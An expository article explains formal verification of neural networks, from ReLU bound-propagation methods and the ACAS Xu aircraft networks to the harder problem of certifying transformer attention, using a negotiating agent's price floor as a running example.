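# The scale gap between formally verified neural networks and transformer language-model agents

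## What does it mean to verify a neural network?

Formally verifying a neural network means proving mathematically that its output satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The difference matters wherever a single failure can do serious harm, which is why much of the early work dealt with aircraft controllers. It also matters for language models, the networks that read and write text, now that people and firms use them as agents to negotiate. A seller using such an agent may want a guarantee that it will never offer or accept a price below some floor, whatever the buyer writes.

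Researchers have proved roughly that kind of guarantee for small networks. Today's negotiating agents run on transformers. Some of the verified networks are transformers too, but the agents' transformers have far more parameters and differ from the verified networks in other ways.

### The problem, stated exactly

A neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns another list. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, and applies a nonlinear function to the result. Most verification work uses the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

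A verification query consists of a network f, a set of inputs X and a property P of the output. The task is to prove that P(f(x)) is true for all x in X, or to find an x in X for which it is false. In *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) define the problem this way for the yearly contest between verification tools. In practice, the tools search for an input in X whose output violates P, and the property holds if no such input exists. Attack algorithms can often find violations quickly by following the network's gradients, but Brix and colleagues point out that the property may still be false when an attack fails. The search therefore has to be exhaustive to prove the property.

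A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true. It is *complete* if it settles every query, given enough time. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they return "unknown" on hard queries. A complete but unsound tool would be of little use to the seller, since its proofs could be wrong.

Soundness is also harder to achieve in software than on paper, because the proofs assume exact real numbers and computers round them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented a sound and complete algorithm for ReLU networks, but acknowledged that their implementation, which used floating-point arithmetic for speed, did not guarantee soundness. Rounding still affects how results are judged. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), put counterexamples that break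 a property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate class, because the verdict on these can depend on how a particular machine runs the network. A seller could allow for errors of that size by proving a price floor one cent higher than the real one, provided that somebody had bounded the rounding error.

The choice of X matters at least as much as the choice of P. Most published certificates concern *local robustness*, which means that the network's classification of a given input x stays the same for every x′ within a perturbation radius ε of x. For an image classifier, no change of at most ε to each pixel can alter the label. A *global property* must hold over the whole input domain.

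A price floor is a global property. It is a single inequality, f(x) ≥ 100, but it must hold for every x in X, which contains every situation the agent might meet, not just inputs near a particular example. Even if somebody certified a small region around each of a thousand past negotiations, the next buyer could open with an offer outside all of those regions, and the certificates would not apply.

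Larger regions also take longer to verify. On one small aircraft network, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around a test point in 6 seconds at a radius of 0.01, but the same query at a radius of 0.1 took 14,560 seconds, or about four hours. They also tried to prove global robustness, which requires any two nearby inputs to give similar outputs. That query needs two copies of the network side by side and isn't confined to a small region, and they could prove it only for small networks.

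Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that nobody can readily specify which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. But properties such as robustness, fairness towards loan applicants and the equivalence of two networks have exact definitions, and so does a price floor, at least when the network's output is a number.

### A pricing rule with two ReLUs

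Consider a toy agent that quotes the price

y = 105 + 10·ReLU(x + t) − 10·ReLU(x),

where x measures the buyer's urgency and t the scarcity of the stock, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The floor is 100. Can the quote ever fall below it?

The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which carries a lowest and a highest value through the network one operation at a time. The sum x + t lies in [0, 2], so ReLU(x + t) does too, and ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1]. The lowest possible quote is then 105 + 0 − 10 = 95 and the highest is 105 + 20 − 0 = 125. Every real quote falls inside [95, 125], but the interval neither proves nor refutes the floor. A quote of 95 is impossible because it would need x + t = 0 and x = 1 at the same time, and t cannot be negative. The interval includes 95 because the method bounds the two ReLUs separately and ignores that both depend on the same x.

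Linear bounds keep that fact. Neither x nor x + t is ever negative here, so both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged. Substituting gives y = 105 + 10(x + t) − 10x, and the x terms cancel to leave y = 105 + 10t. The true range is therefore [105, 115], so the output is always at least 5 above the floor.

A zonotope gives the same answer by describing a set of values as a centre plus a weighted sum of directions, with each weight between −1 and 1. Here, x = 0.5 + 0.5a and t = 0.5 + 0.5b, where a and b are the weights. The terms containing a cancel, so the quote is 110 + 5b and its range is again [105, 115].

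The example has been too easy so far because no ReLU has switched between its two linear pieces. If x instead runs from −1 to 1, with negative values representing a buyer in no hurry, the true range is still [105, 115], because ReLU(x + t) exceeds ReLU(x) by between 0 and t. Proving this takes more work because ReLU(x) is now flat for negative x and sloped for positive x, so no single straight line describes it.

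The standard remedy is a *relaxation*, which replaces the true function with a simpler shape that encloses it. On the interval from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and it never falls below the line αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. The lower line works for ReLU(x + t) as well. To bound the quote from below, put the lower line in place of ReLU(x + t), which the formula adds, and the upper line in place of ReLU(x), which the formula subtracts:

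y ≥ 105 + 10α(x + t) − 5(x + 1) = 100 + (10α − 5)x + 10αt.

With α = 0 or α = 1, the right-hand side can drop to 95, no better than the interval bound. With α = ½, the x cancels and the bound becomes 100 + 5t, which is just enough to prove the floor of 100. *Linear bound propagation* carries such lines through a network layer by layer, and CROWN is its best-known version. A refinement, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent, which in this example means finding α = ½.

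A zonotope can also cover the bent ReLUs. It encloses each one in a slanted band and adds one more weight for the band's width. With the usual choice of band, the zonotope gives a lowest quote of 98.3 here, so the proof fails.

Suppose the seller raises the floor to 103. The property is still true because the true minimum is 105, but no slope α lifts the linear bound above 100. *Branch and bound* proves the property by splitting the query into two easy cases that together cover every input. If x ≥ 0, both ReLUs pass their inputs through and y = 105 + 10t, as before. If x ≤ 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and y = 105 + 10·ReLU(x + t), which cannot be less than 105.

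| Method | Range of y for x in [0, 1] | Range of y for x in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 95 to 125 | 95 to 125 |
| Zonotope | 105 to 115 | 98.3 to 120 |
| Linear bounds, best slopes | 105 to 115 | 100 to 118.3 |
| Linear bounds, split at x = 0 | no split needed | 105 to 115 |
| True range | 105 to 115 | 105 to 115 |

Branch and bound makes an incomplete method complete for ReLU networks, because once every ReLU has a fixed state, the network is linear on each piece and a linear solver can check it exactly. The difficulty is that a network with n undecided ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of states, and so up to 2ⁿ pieces to check.

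### Hard in the worst case

That exponential is probably unavoidable in general. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it among a large family of problems for which nobody has found an algorithm that is fast on every instance. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each demanding that at least one of three true-or-false statements be true. Each variable becomes an input near 0 or 1, with extra ReLUs to rule out values in between. For a clause with statements q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

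1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

which equals 1 if any of the three is true and 0 if all are false. The network then adds up its clauses. Asking whether the total can reach the number of clauses is the same as asking whether the formula has a solution, so a fast method for every verification query would also be a fast method for 3-SAT. Depth is not the cause: Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark of such puzzles encoded in networks with a single hidden layer.

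Strictly speaking, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether a violation exists. Anyone can check a proposed violation by running the network once, but no comparably short check is known for the claim that none exists, which is the claim the seller cares about.

The theorem is about the worst case over all networks and properties, and a trained network need not resemble an encoded logic puzzle. In their aircraft experiments, Katz and colleagues often had to split on only about 10% of the ReLUs before the bounds fixed the state of all the others. The theorem also doesn't rule out incomplete methods. Interval arithmetic takes little more computation than running the network, but its bounds are loose. NP-hardness is therefore weak evidence that any particular agent can't be verified, but it is a good reason to expect no method that works on all of them and to judge scalability by experiment.

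Bollig shows that verification of ReLU networks is decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always terminates with the right answer. The proof rewrites the network as a formula of linear arithmetic, with two cases for each ReLU. This rewriting works only for piecewise linear functions, so it doesn't cover the exponentials inside a transformer.

### The aircraft networks

The classic success is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It was designed around a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that turned sensor readings into advice, and an early prototype replaced the table with 45 small networks that together needed less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 parameters. It returns a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong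 turn left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One has almost the form of a price floor, except that it sets an upper limit: if the intruder is far away and much slower than the aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500. They proved it for 41 of the 45 networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and some 1.5 million case splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations that a single network could in theory require. They also ran out of time on the property with the widest input set, which let the distance, both angles and both speeds vary almost without restriction.

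Some properties turned out to be false. For one network, the search found an input on which the advice disagreed with the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. Verification also involves writing the right P. Another property failed on 35 networks, and the team then decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was too strict.

Nine years later, the benchmark is close to routine. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, including those Reluplex had failed to solve, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. The tools proved 139 and refuted 47. Branching still matters, though. A deliberately simple entry that used CROWN-style bounds without branching, and ran without a graphics processor, proved only 54.

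This is feasible largely because the network has only five inputs. A verifier can split the input set into smaller pieces, and halving each of five ranges produces 32 boxes, while halving each of a hundred would produce about 10³⁰. A query's *effective input dimension* is the number of input coordinates that may vary, and it can be small even when the network is large.

### The parts of a transformer

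A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, or a few digits. A table assigns each token a vector of numbers, its *embedding*, and the model also encodes the token's position. A message of n tokens becomes n vectors, and a stack of layers with the same structure transforms them. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

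An *attention head* lets information move between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to obtain a query q, a key k and a value v. The score of token j for token i is the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by a constant. The softmax function then takes the exponential of each score for token i and divides it by the sum of those exponentials, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted average of the values vⱼ. In a model that writes text, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens. A layer has several heads working in parallel, and another matrix combines their outputs.

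The *feed-forward block* is a small network of the familiar kind that processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input. *Layer normalisation* keeps the numbers in a workable range by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and then rescaling and shifting the result.

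After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

Only one of these parts, a feed-forward block with ReLUs, resembles the pricing example. Attention multiplies weights and values that both depend on the input, and layer normalisation divides by a quantity that also depends on it, so each needs its own relaxations. A transformer also returns probabilities for one token, rather than a price as the toy agent did. It must run several times to produce a reply such as "I could go down to 98", but the seller's floor applies to the finished sentence.

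## Why is attention harder to bound than a ReLU layer?

Splitting an undecided ReLU at zero makes it exactly linear. The operations in an attention head offer no such shortcut.

In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers. It carries linear bounds through the network much as CROWN does, so it needs a linear upper and lower bound for every nonlinear operation. Unlike ordinary feed-forward networks, attention includes operations that multiply or divide two varying quantities, and each token's output depends on every token the head can attend to.

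### Multiplying queries by keys

A score is a sum of products qk, one for each coordinate of the query and key vectors. Suppose that q lies between l_q and u_q, and k between l_k and u_k. Then neither factor can be below its lower end or above its upper end, so

(q − l_q)(k − l_k) ≥ 0 and (u_q − q)(u_k − k) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives two lower bounds on the product, both linear in q and k:

qk ≥ l_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·l_k
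qk ≥ u_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·u_k

Pairing the lower end of one factor with the upper end of the other gives two upper bounds in the same way:

qk ≤ l_k·q + u_q·k − u_q·l_k
qk ≤ u_k·q + l_q·k − l_q·u_k

These four planes form the *McCormick envelope*, the tightest convex shape that encloses a product over a box.

The gap between the product and the first lower plane is (q − l_q)(k − l_k), and the gap to the second is (u_q − q)(u_k − k). Let w_q and w_k be the widths of the ranges of q and k, and let s and t be the fractions of those ranges that lie below q and k. The gap to the nearer plane is then w_q·w_k times the smaller of st and (1 − s)(1 − t). It is largest in the middle of the box, where both expressions equal ¼, so the envelope is off by at most w_q·w_k/4. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], the maximum error is 1, which occurs at q = k = 0, where the product is 0 but the envelope allows any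 value from −1 to 1.

Linear bound propagation can use only one lower and one upper plane. Shi and colleagues use the first lower plane and the second upper plane, and prove that no other choice has a smaller total gap over the box. The average gap is w_q·w_k/4, but at one corner it reaches w_q·w_k.

A head in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, adds up 64 of these products and divides the sum by √64 = 8. If every coordinate has width w, the error in the score can reach

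64 · (w²/4) / 8 = 2w².

At a width of 0.1 the error is 0.02, which hardly matters. At a width of 1 the error is 2, which multiplies a token's weight before normalisation by about 7.4 because the softmax exponentiates scores.

This is the error at one point in the box, and it may not appear in the final bound. The 128 coordinates can't all vary independently, as they would have to for the score to be sure of reaching such values somewhere, because the head computes the 64 query coordinates from one token's vector and the 64 key coordinates from another's. Take a head with q = (x, −x) and k = (y, y), where x and y lie in [−1, 1]. Its score before scaling is xy − xy, which is always zero, but bounding the two products separately gives a range from −2 to 2. In the pricing rule with two ReLUs, linear bounds kept x as a variable, so it could cancel. The bounds on the two products don't cancel,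 because the lower bound on xy − xy subtracts a plane above the surface from a plane below it.

Branching also helps less with products than with ReLUs. One split makes a ReLU exact, but halving the range of q just halves a product's gap, which disappears only when one factor is fixed at a single value. Products do better in very small regions, such as those in local robustness queries with a small radius, because their error shrinks with the square of the width, while an undecided ReLU's error can be a quarter of its input's width. A price floor has to hold over wide ranges, where this quadratic scaling makes the product's error large.

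### A softmax over two tokens

Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores s₁ and s₂ each lie in [−1, 1]. The first token's weight is 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)). Since s₂ − s₁ ranges from −2 to 2, both tokens' weights lie between 0.119 and 0.881.

Suppose the two tokens have values of 100 and 110. A verifier that bounds each weight separately, between 0.119 and 0.881, finds that the output lies between about 25 and 185. The head's real output is a weighted average of the two values, so it always lies between 100 and 110. An output of 25 would need weights that sum to 0.24, and an output of 185 would need weights that sum to 1.76. Adding the constraint that the weights sum to one turns the output into 110 − 10a, where a is the first weight, and gives the exact range of 101.2 to 108.8. The verifier can then prove that the output stays above a price floor of 100, which it can't do with the separate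 bounds alone.

The bounds also depend on how the verifier writes the softmax. The textbook formula divides e^(s₁) by e^(s₁) + e^(s₂). Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range of 0.07 to 3.7 for the weight, although a weight can't exceed 1. The form used above avoids this because it contains only the difference between the scores. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that a 2021 verifier by Bonaert and colleagues adopted the form based on score differences and enforced the constraint that the weights sum to 1, which Shi and colleagues had not used.

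Those earlier verifiers split the softmax into a sum of exponentials and a reciprocal, and put a straight line above and below each curve. An exponential curves upwards, so a chord between its endpoints lies above it and a tangent lies below. Wei and colleagues improve on this in two stages. Their "exponential-reciprocal" bounds keep the same split, but replace a line with the curve itself wherever the curve has the shape a convex solver requires. Their "log-sum-exp" bounds start from the logarithm of the weight, which is a concave function of the scores, and exponentiate afterwards. For the two-token head, their formulas give the following bounds when the scores are equal and the true weight is 0.5.

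| Bounds on the first weight at equal scores | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Constant interval | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Linear | 0.206 | 0.912 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The linear upper bound is worse than the constant one here. The step after the exponential is a division, so the verifier has to keep its linear lower bound on the exponential from going negative, which forces it to use a poor tangent.

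Wei and colleagues prove that the log-sum-exp upper bound is always at least as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one, which in turn is always at least as tight as the linear one. For the lower bounds, the proof of the last step covers only two tokens, and exceptions occur with more. In their numerical tests with more tokens, the log-sum-exp upper bound was about twice as tight as the exponential-reciprocal one, and the log-sum-exp lower bound was tighter than its counterpart by a factor of three or more in some settings.

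### Weighting the values

The attention head's final step multiplies each token's weight by its value. When both vary, bounding their product requires the same kind of planes as the earlier product and loses more precision. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't remove this loss, because a token's weight and value depend on the same vector.

Suppose the second of two tokens has a fixed score of 0 and a fixed value of 100. The first has a score of x and a value of 110 − 5x, with x between −1 and 1. Its attention weight runs from 0.269 to 0.731 and its value from 105 to 115. Combining these ranges as if they were independent gives an output between 101.3 and 111.0. The true range is only 103.7 to 105.0, because the first token's value falls as its weight rises.

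A better softmax bound would not help here. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that on heads of this kind, no method that uses only the ranges of each score and value can give a tighter bound. Those ranges also allow for a token whose score and value vary independently, and for that token the true maximum is 111.0. A tighter certificate has to account for how the score and value vary together.

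### Layer normalisation and GELU

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean is linear, so it needs no approximation. Dividing by the standard deviation requires squares, a square root, a reciprocal and a product. Shi and colleagues bound each of the first three with a chord and a tangent.

A two-entry vector shows how loose the bounds can become when each step of layer normalisation is bounded separately. Suppose the first entry lies in [3, 5] and the second in [0, 2]. The first entry's distance from the mean and the standard deviation both equal half the difference between the entries, so the normalised first entry is always 1, ignoring the learned rescaling and the tiny constant that prevents division by zero. But the numerator and denominator each range from 0.5 to 2.5, so dividing their intervals gives a bound of [0.2, 5].

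The squares make the bounds even looser for longer vectors. Suppose a perturbation can have any direction but a total length of at most ρ. It can change one coordinate by a lot or many coordinates by a little, but a verifier that bounds each square separately allows every coordinate to change by nearly ρ at once. Ataei calculates that this overstates the perturbation's squared contribution to the variance by a factor of d − 1 for a vector with d entries, or 767 in GPT-2 small.

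Shi and colleagues largely avoided the problem by removing the variance from layer normalisation in the models they verified. They report comparable accuracy and tighter bounds. Their main certificates therefore apply to a modified transformer, and the same method isn't available for an agent already trained with ordinary layer normalisation.

They also used ReLU in the feed-forward blocks, whereas GPT-2 uses the Gaussian error linear unit, GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. On [−1, 1] it lies between the lines z/2 and z/2 + 0.341, while ReLU's upper line is z/2 + 0.5, so GELU is slightly easier to enclose on this interval. But it is harder to bound exactly by splitting the interval, because GELU is never exactly linear and every split leaves some error.

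### The hard part is the product

Ataei argues that the main obstacle to bounding attention is the product of query and key rather than the exponentials in softmax, and supports this with a set of theorems about a single head. In these theorems, the head's weights are fixed, each token's vector can vary within a convex set, and the task is to find the maximum of a linear function of the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to the difference between two candidate next words' scores.

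| What may vary | Finding one head's worst output |
|---|---|
| Each score within its own interval, values fixed | Exact, by sorting the values |
| Every token except the query, in boxes or ellipsoids | Exact, in polynomial time |
| Every token, each from a list of candidates | Exact, in polynomial time |
| The query and one other token, in boxes | NP-hard |
| The same, with a score range between 1.12 and 2 | No efficient method gets within 1/200 of the output's range every time, unless P = NP |

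The first row contains a full softmax but is easy to bound. The output is largest when every token whose value is above some cut-off has its highest allowed score and the rest have their lowest, so trying each possible cut-off finds the maximum.

The second row is also easy, for a reason that a little algebra shows. Write hⱼ for the value of token j. The head's output is the sum of e^(sⱼ)·hⱼ divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ), so it exceeds a number λ exactly when

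Σ e^(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) > 0.

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately and look for the λ at which the maxima sum to zero. In the example with the falling value, the fixed token contributes 100 − λ and the other contributes e^x(110 − 5x − λ). At λ = 105, the first is −5 and the second is at most 5, reached at x = 0, so 105 is the exact maximum.

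Once the query also varies, the terms no longer separate, because the query appears in every score. Ataei's proof of NP-hardness needs only two tokens. It starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the nodes of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. The corners of the two boxes represent possible divisions, and the score between the tokens measures how many links run between the groups in each division. The head's output rises with that score, so finding the maximum output solves the maximum cut problem.

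The problem is tractable when each token has a list of candidates, because the algorithm can solve a fixed-query problem for each of the query's candidates. With 20 tokens and ten candidates for each, there are 10²⁰ possible inputs but only about 2,000 scores to compute.

Because text consists of discrete tokens, it offers some easy cases, but mostly in the first layer. There, a head's inputs are the embeddings of individual tokens, so the candidate vectors at one position don't depend on the tokens at other positions. From the second layer on, each vector also contains information from earlier tokens. If the buyer's message can vary, so can the queries at every later position that attends to it, including those in the agent's own reply.

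The hardness theorems also have limits. They cover boxes, and Ataei leaves open how hard the problem is when several tokens vary within balls, the sets used in the GPT-2 experiments. As with ReLU networks, a trained head need not resemble an encoded puzzle. The last row of the table is more worrying in practice because it applies at moderate score ranges and to every efficient method, including any not yet invented.

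### A tighter certificate, tested on GPT-2

Ataei also constructs a certificate for a varying query using conic programming, a type of convex optimisation with standard solvers. The method replaces each product of two unknowns, including each token's weight times its own perturbation, with a new variable and puts these variables in a single matrix. The scores and the output are then linear in the matrix entries. Real inputs give matrices of rank one, but solvers can't handle that condition efficiently, so the relaxation requires only that the matrix have no negative eigenvalues. Its lower bound on the exponential is exact, and its upper bound is a chord.

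The resulting bound has *second-order accuracy*, meaning that halving the perturbation radius cuts the error to about a quarter, whereas a first-order bound's error only halves. The head's output moves in proportion to the radius, so a first-order bound overstates that movement by a roughly constant fraction however small the radius is. A second-order bound becomes nearly exact as the radius shrinks.

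Solvers round their numbers. In a preliminary run on 60,154 instances, the solver's answer fell below an attainable value 230 times, so it would not have been a valid upper bound in those cases. Ataei therefore uses the solver's output to derive a separate bound that holds even if the solver stops early, and adds an allowance for rounding.

The tests cover all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. The comparison with CROWN used the first five tokens of five short prompts as input to each head, and allowed perturbations within a ball around each normalised vector, with a radius set as a percentage of the vector's length. The table gives the median error of each bound as a fraction of the distance the output can actually move.

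| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 1% | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.022 |
| Fixed | 2% | 0.255 | 0.199 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 0.2% | 0.186 | 0.159 | 0.019 |
| Varying | 1% | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

The conic certificate was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, and by at least a factor of two in 96% of them. Interval arithmetic had median errors between 5.7 and 19 times the true movement, which is too large to be useful. Ataei measured the errors against exact worst cases when the query was fixed, and against the worst input found by a search when the query varied.

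CROWN's error also shrank roughly with the square of the radius, although nobody has proved that it must. With a fixed query, the conic method's measured advantage was therefore a smaller constant factor, and CROWN's error stayed between four and five times as large. With a varying query, the ratio grew from about 8 at the smallest radius to 22 at the largest. CROWN already used the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues, so these errors remain after that improvement.

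The radii are also small. When all tokens may move by 1% of their length, 94% of the cases fall in a range where several tokens compete for attention. Every method Ataei tried on synthetic heads gives loose bounds in that range. Over longer stretches of the prompts, the conic certificate's median error at that radius was 13.5% of the output's movement. On one prompt, splitting the score ranges reduced the median remaining uncertainty from 8.7% to 2.0%, using 24 solver runs per head.

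With five tokens, CROWN takes about a hundredth of a second per case, while the conic certificate with a varying query takes a median of 22 seconds. The certificate's median rises to 115 seconds with nine tokens and 382 seconds with 13. At that rate, bounding all 144 heads once, at a single position in a 13-token text, would take about 15 hours.

Even then, the seller would have 144 separate statements about heads but none about the model as a whole. Ataei's certificates take the normalised vectors as given, so they don't cover layer normalisation, the feed-forward blocks or the path from one layer to the next. The work is a recent preprint by a single author, and although the code is public, other researchers have had little time to check the proofs.

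### Errors add up across operations

A whole network chains these operations together, and Ataei explains why bounding them one at a time gives such loose results. Each operation reaches its worst case at a different input. A method that handles them separately adds up the worst cases as if one input could produce them all. Ataei proves that such methods can't avoid this sum on the curved part of the function, which is what remains after subtracting a linear approximation. For a single layer of operations, the choice of slopes makes no difference. In the experiments on single heads, giving α-CROWN up to 500 rounds of slope optimisation changed its median error relative to the conic certificate by less than 0.1%.

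Ataei measured the effect on the path from one GPT-2 block to a head in the next block, with one token perturbed. The theory predicted that bounds on the curved part would be too large by a median factor of 140, and CROWN's bounds were slightly looser than predicted. Most of the excess came from the components of GELU and from the products of attention weights and values. The linear part of the computation doesn't have this problem, so the factor of 140 doesn't apply to a bound on the whole block.

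Shi and colleagues had already found that certificates weakened with depth in much smaller models. They compared the radius they could certify for one word with the distance to the nearest other word that changed the model's answer. On restaurant and business reviews, the certified radius averaged 48% of that distance for one-layer models and 7% for three-layer models.

### Inputs of any length

All of these results assume a fixed number of tokens. A buyer's message can be any length, and without a limit, verification might not just be slow but impossible for any algorithm.

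No verifier can work for all transformers. Bollig cites a proof that the general architecture is Turing-complete, so with suitable weights it can carry out any computation a computer program can. A verifier for all such transformers would have to decide whether an arbitrary program ever produces a given output, which is impossible. This argument applies to an idealised transformer, which in Bollig's definition computes with exact real numbers and may generate tokens forever.

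Exact arithmetic matters here, as a similar result for recurrent networks shows. These networks are an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates a memory. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some input sequence brings the output to at least one half. The proof stores strings of any length in the digits of a single number, which requires unlimited precision. If the memory can hold only zeros and ones, the problem becomes decidable.

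Theorists often simplify the softmax as well. *Leftmost-hard* attention gives all the weight to the first token with the highest score, and *average-hard* attention divides it equally among the tokens tied for the highest score. For scores of 3, 7, 4 and 7, the weights are (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0, 0.5) respectively. A softmax would give every token some weight, so a theorem about hard attention doesn't automatically apply to the heads in a language model. Bollig describes the search for transformer types with decidable properties as largely unexplored.

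A deployed agent rounds its numbers to a fixed number of bits and reads at most a fixed number of tokens, so it has finitely many possible inputs. In principle, a verifier could verify a deterministic agent's price floor by trying them all. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ possible messages of 20 tokens.

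## How large are the transformers that have been certified?

Shi and colleagues, and researchers building on their work, have certified text transformers with one to six layers. Going by the published widths, these models have between half a million and nine million weights, excluding embeddings, compared with about 85 million in GPT-2 small. All the certified models classify sentences as positive or negative, and most of the certificates cover changes to only one word.

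### What one certificate covers

Shi and colleagues trained their models from scratch on film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses. Each model has one to three layers, four attention heads, vectors of 256 numbers and a feed-forward block with 512 units. The models label about 83% of SST sentences and 91.5% of Yelp reviews correctly.

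Each query lets the embedding of one word in a test sentence move anywhere within a distance ε of its original position, while the other words stay fixed. The effective input dimension is therefore 256, compared with five for the aircraft networks. The verifier must prove that the correct label's score stays above the other label's. A binary search then finds the largest ε for which the proof succeeds, which is the certified radius for that word. Shi and colleagues repeated this for every position in ten test sentences of up to 32 tokens.

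On Yelp, the certified radius for the three-layer model averaged 0.072. The nearest real word that changed the model's answer was 1.09 away on average, about 15 times as far. When two words varied at once, in sentences of up to 16 tokens, the average radius was 0.035. In *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran no experiments with more than three varying words because the radii would have been too small to compare methods, but a buyer's next message can differ from the last one in every word.

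The radii give some indication of which words matter most to a model's answer. Shi and colleagues divided each word's radius by the length of its embedding. The words with the smallest results should matter most, and in a one-layer Yelp model these were mostly words like "terrible", "great" and "best". SST includes human ratings of how positive or negative each word is, on a scale from 0 to 4 with 2 as neutral. The words ranked least important using the certificates were on average 0.01 from neutral, compared with 0.40 for those ranked least important using the model's gradients.

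These results depend heavily on the altered layer normalisation. With the standard version, the certified radius for a one-layer Yelp model averaged 0.13% of the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer, instead of 48%. GPT-2 uses the standard version, so these bounds would have been nearly useless for certifying even a one-layer model built like GPT-2.

### Making the computation affordable

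CROWN works backwards from a neuron's output, replacing each operation with its linear bounds until only the network's input remains. Positive and negative weights can cancel along the way. A forward method instead carries bounds from the input towards the output. It needs less computation, but it keeps separate linear upper and lower bounds for each neuron, and the gap between them grows with the absolute size of the weights, so much of the cancellation is lost.

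Each position in a transformer's attention layer depends on the others, so the backward method has to store coefficients for every pair of positions, and their number grows with the square of the sentence length. Shi and colleagues therefore go forward through the attention layers, where they track only the words that may vary, and backward through everything else. They compared this mixed method with the fully backward and fully forward methods on models with a quarter of the usual width. On Yelp, the mixed method certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds, and the fully backward method certified 0.947 in 140 seconds. The fully forward method took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

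DeepT, which Bonaert and colleagues published in 2021, uses zonotopes instead. An ordinary zonotope fits a ball around an embedding poorly because its weights can each range from −1 to 1 independently, which describes a box. In 256 dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around a ball are 16 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. DeepT's *multi-norm zonotope* adds a second group of weights and limits their combined length, so it can represent the ball exactly.

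Zonotopes also preserve some of the cancellation that is lost when each product is bounded separately. For the head with q = (x, −x) and k = (y, y), a zonotope verifier can add the coefficients of xy first and get the exact score of zero, instead of a range from −2 to 2. But a zonotope also has to enclose each nonlinear function between parallel lines, which is why the proof failed in the pricing example. Huang and colleagues report that DeepT was notably more efficient than the method of Shi and colleagues but did not give better verification results.

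### Exact answers and case splitting

Certified radii from bound propagation are only lower limits on how far a word can safely move. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, compute the exact distance by changing the transformer. They replace softmax with *sparsemax*, which subtracts a common threshold from all the scores, sets any negative results to zero, and chooses the threshold so that the weights sum to one. For two tokens the first weight is

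(1 + s₁ − s₂)/2, cut off at 0 and 1.

With scores of 1.5 and 0, sparsemax gives weights of 1 and 0, whereas softmax gives 0.82 and 0.18.

Sparsemax is piecewise linear, so a solver can represent it with binary variables that record which piece applies. The products of queries with keys, and of attention weights with values, remain as quadratic constraints. Liao and colleagues then use the solver to find the closest input within the allowed region that the model misclassifies. If the solver finishes, the distance to that input is the true radius. They present the method for classification and note that a version for networks with numerical outputs, which a price floor would need, follows similarly.

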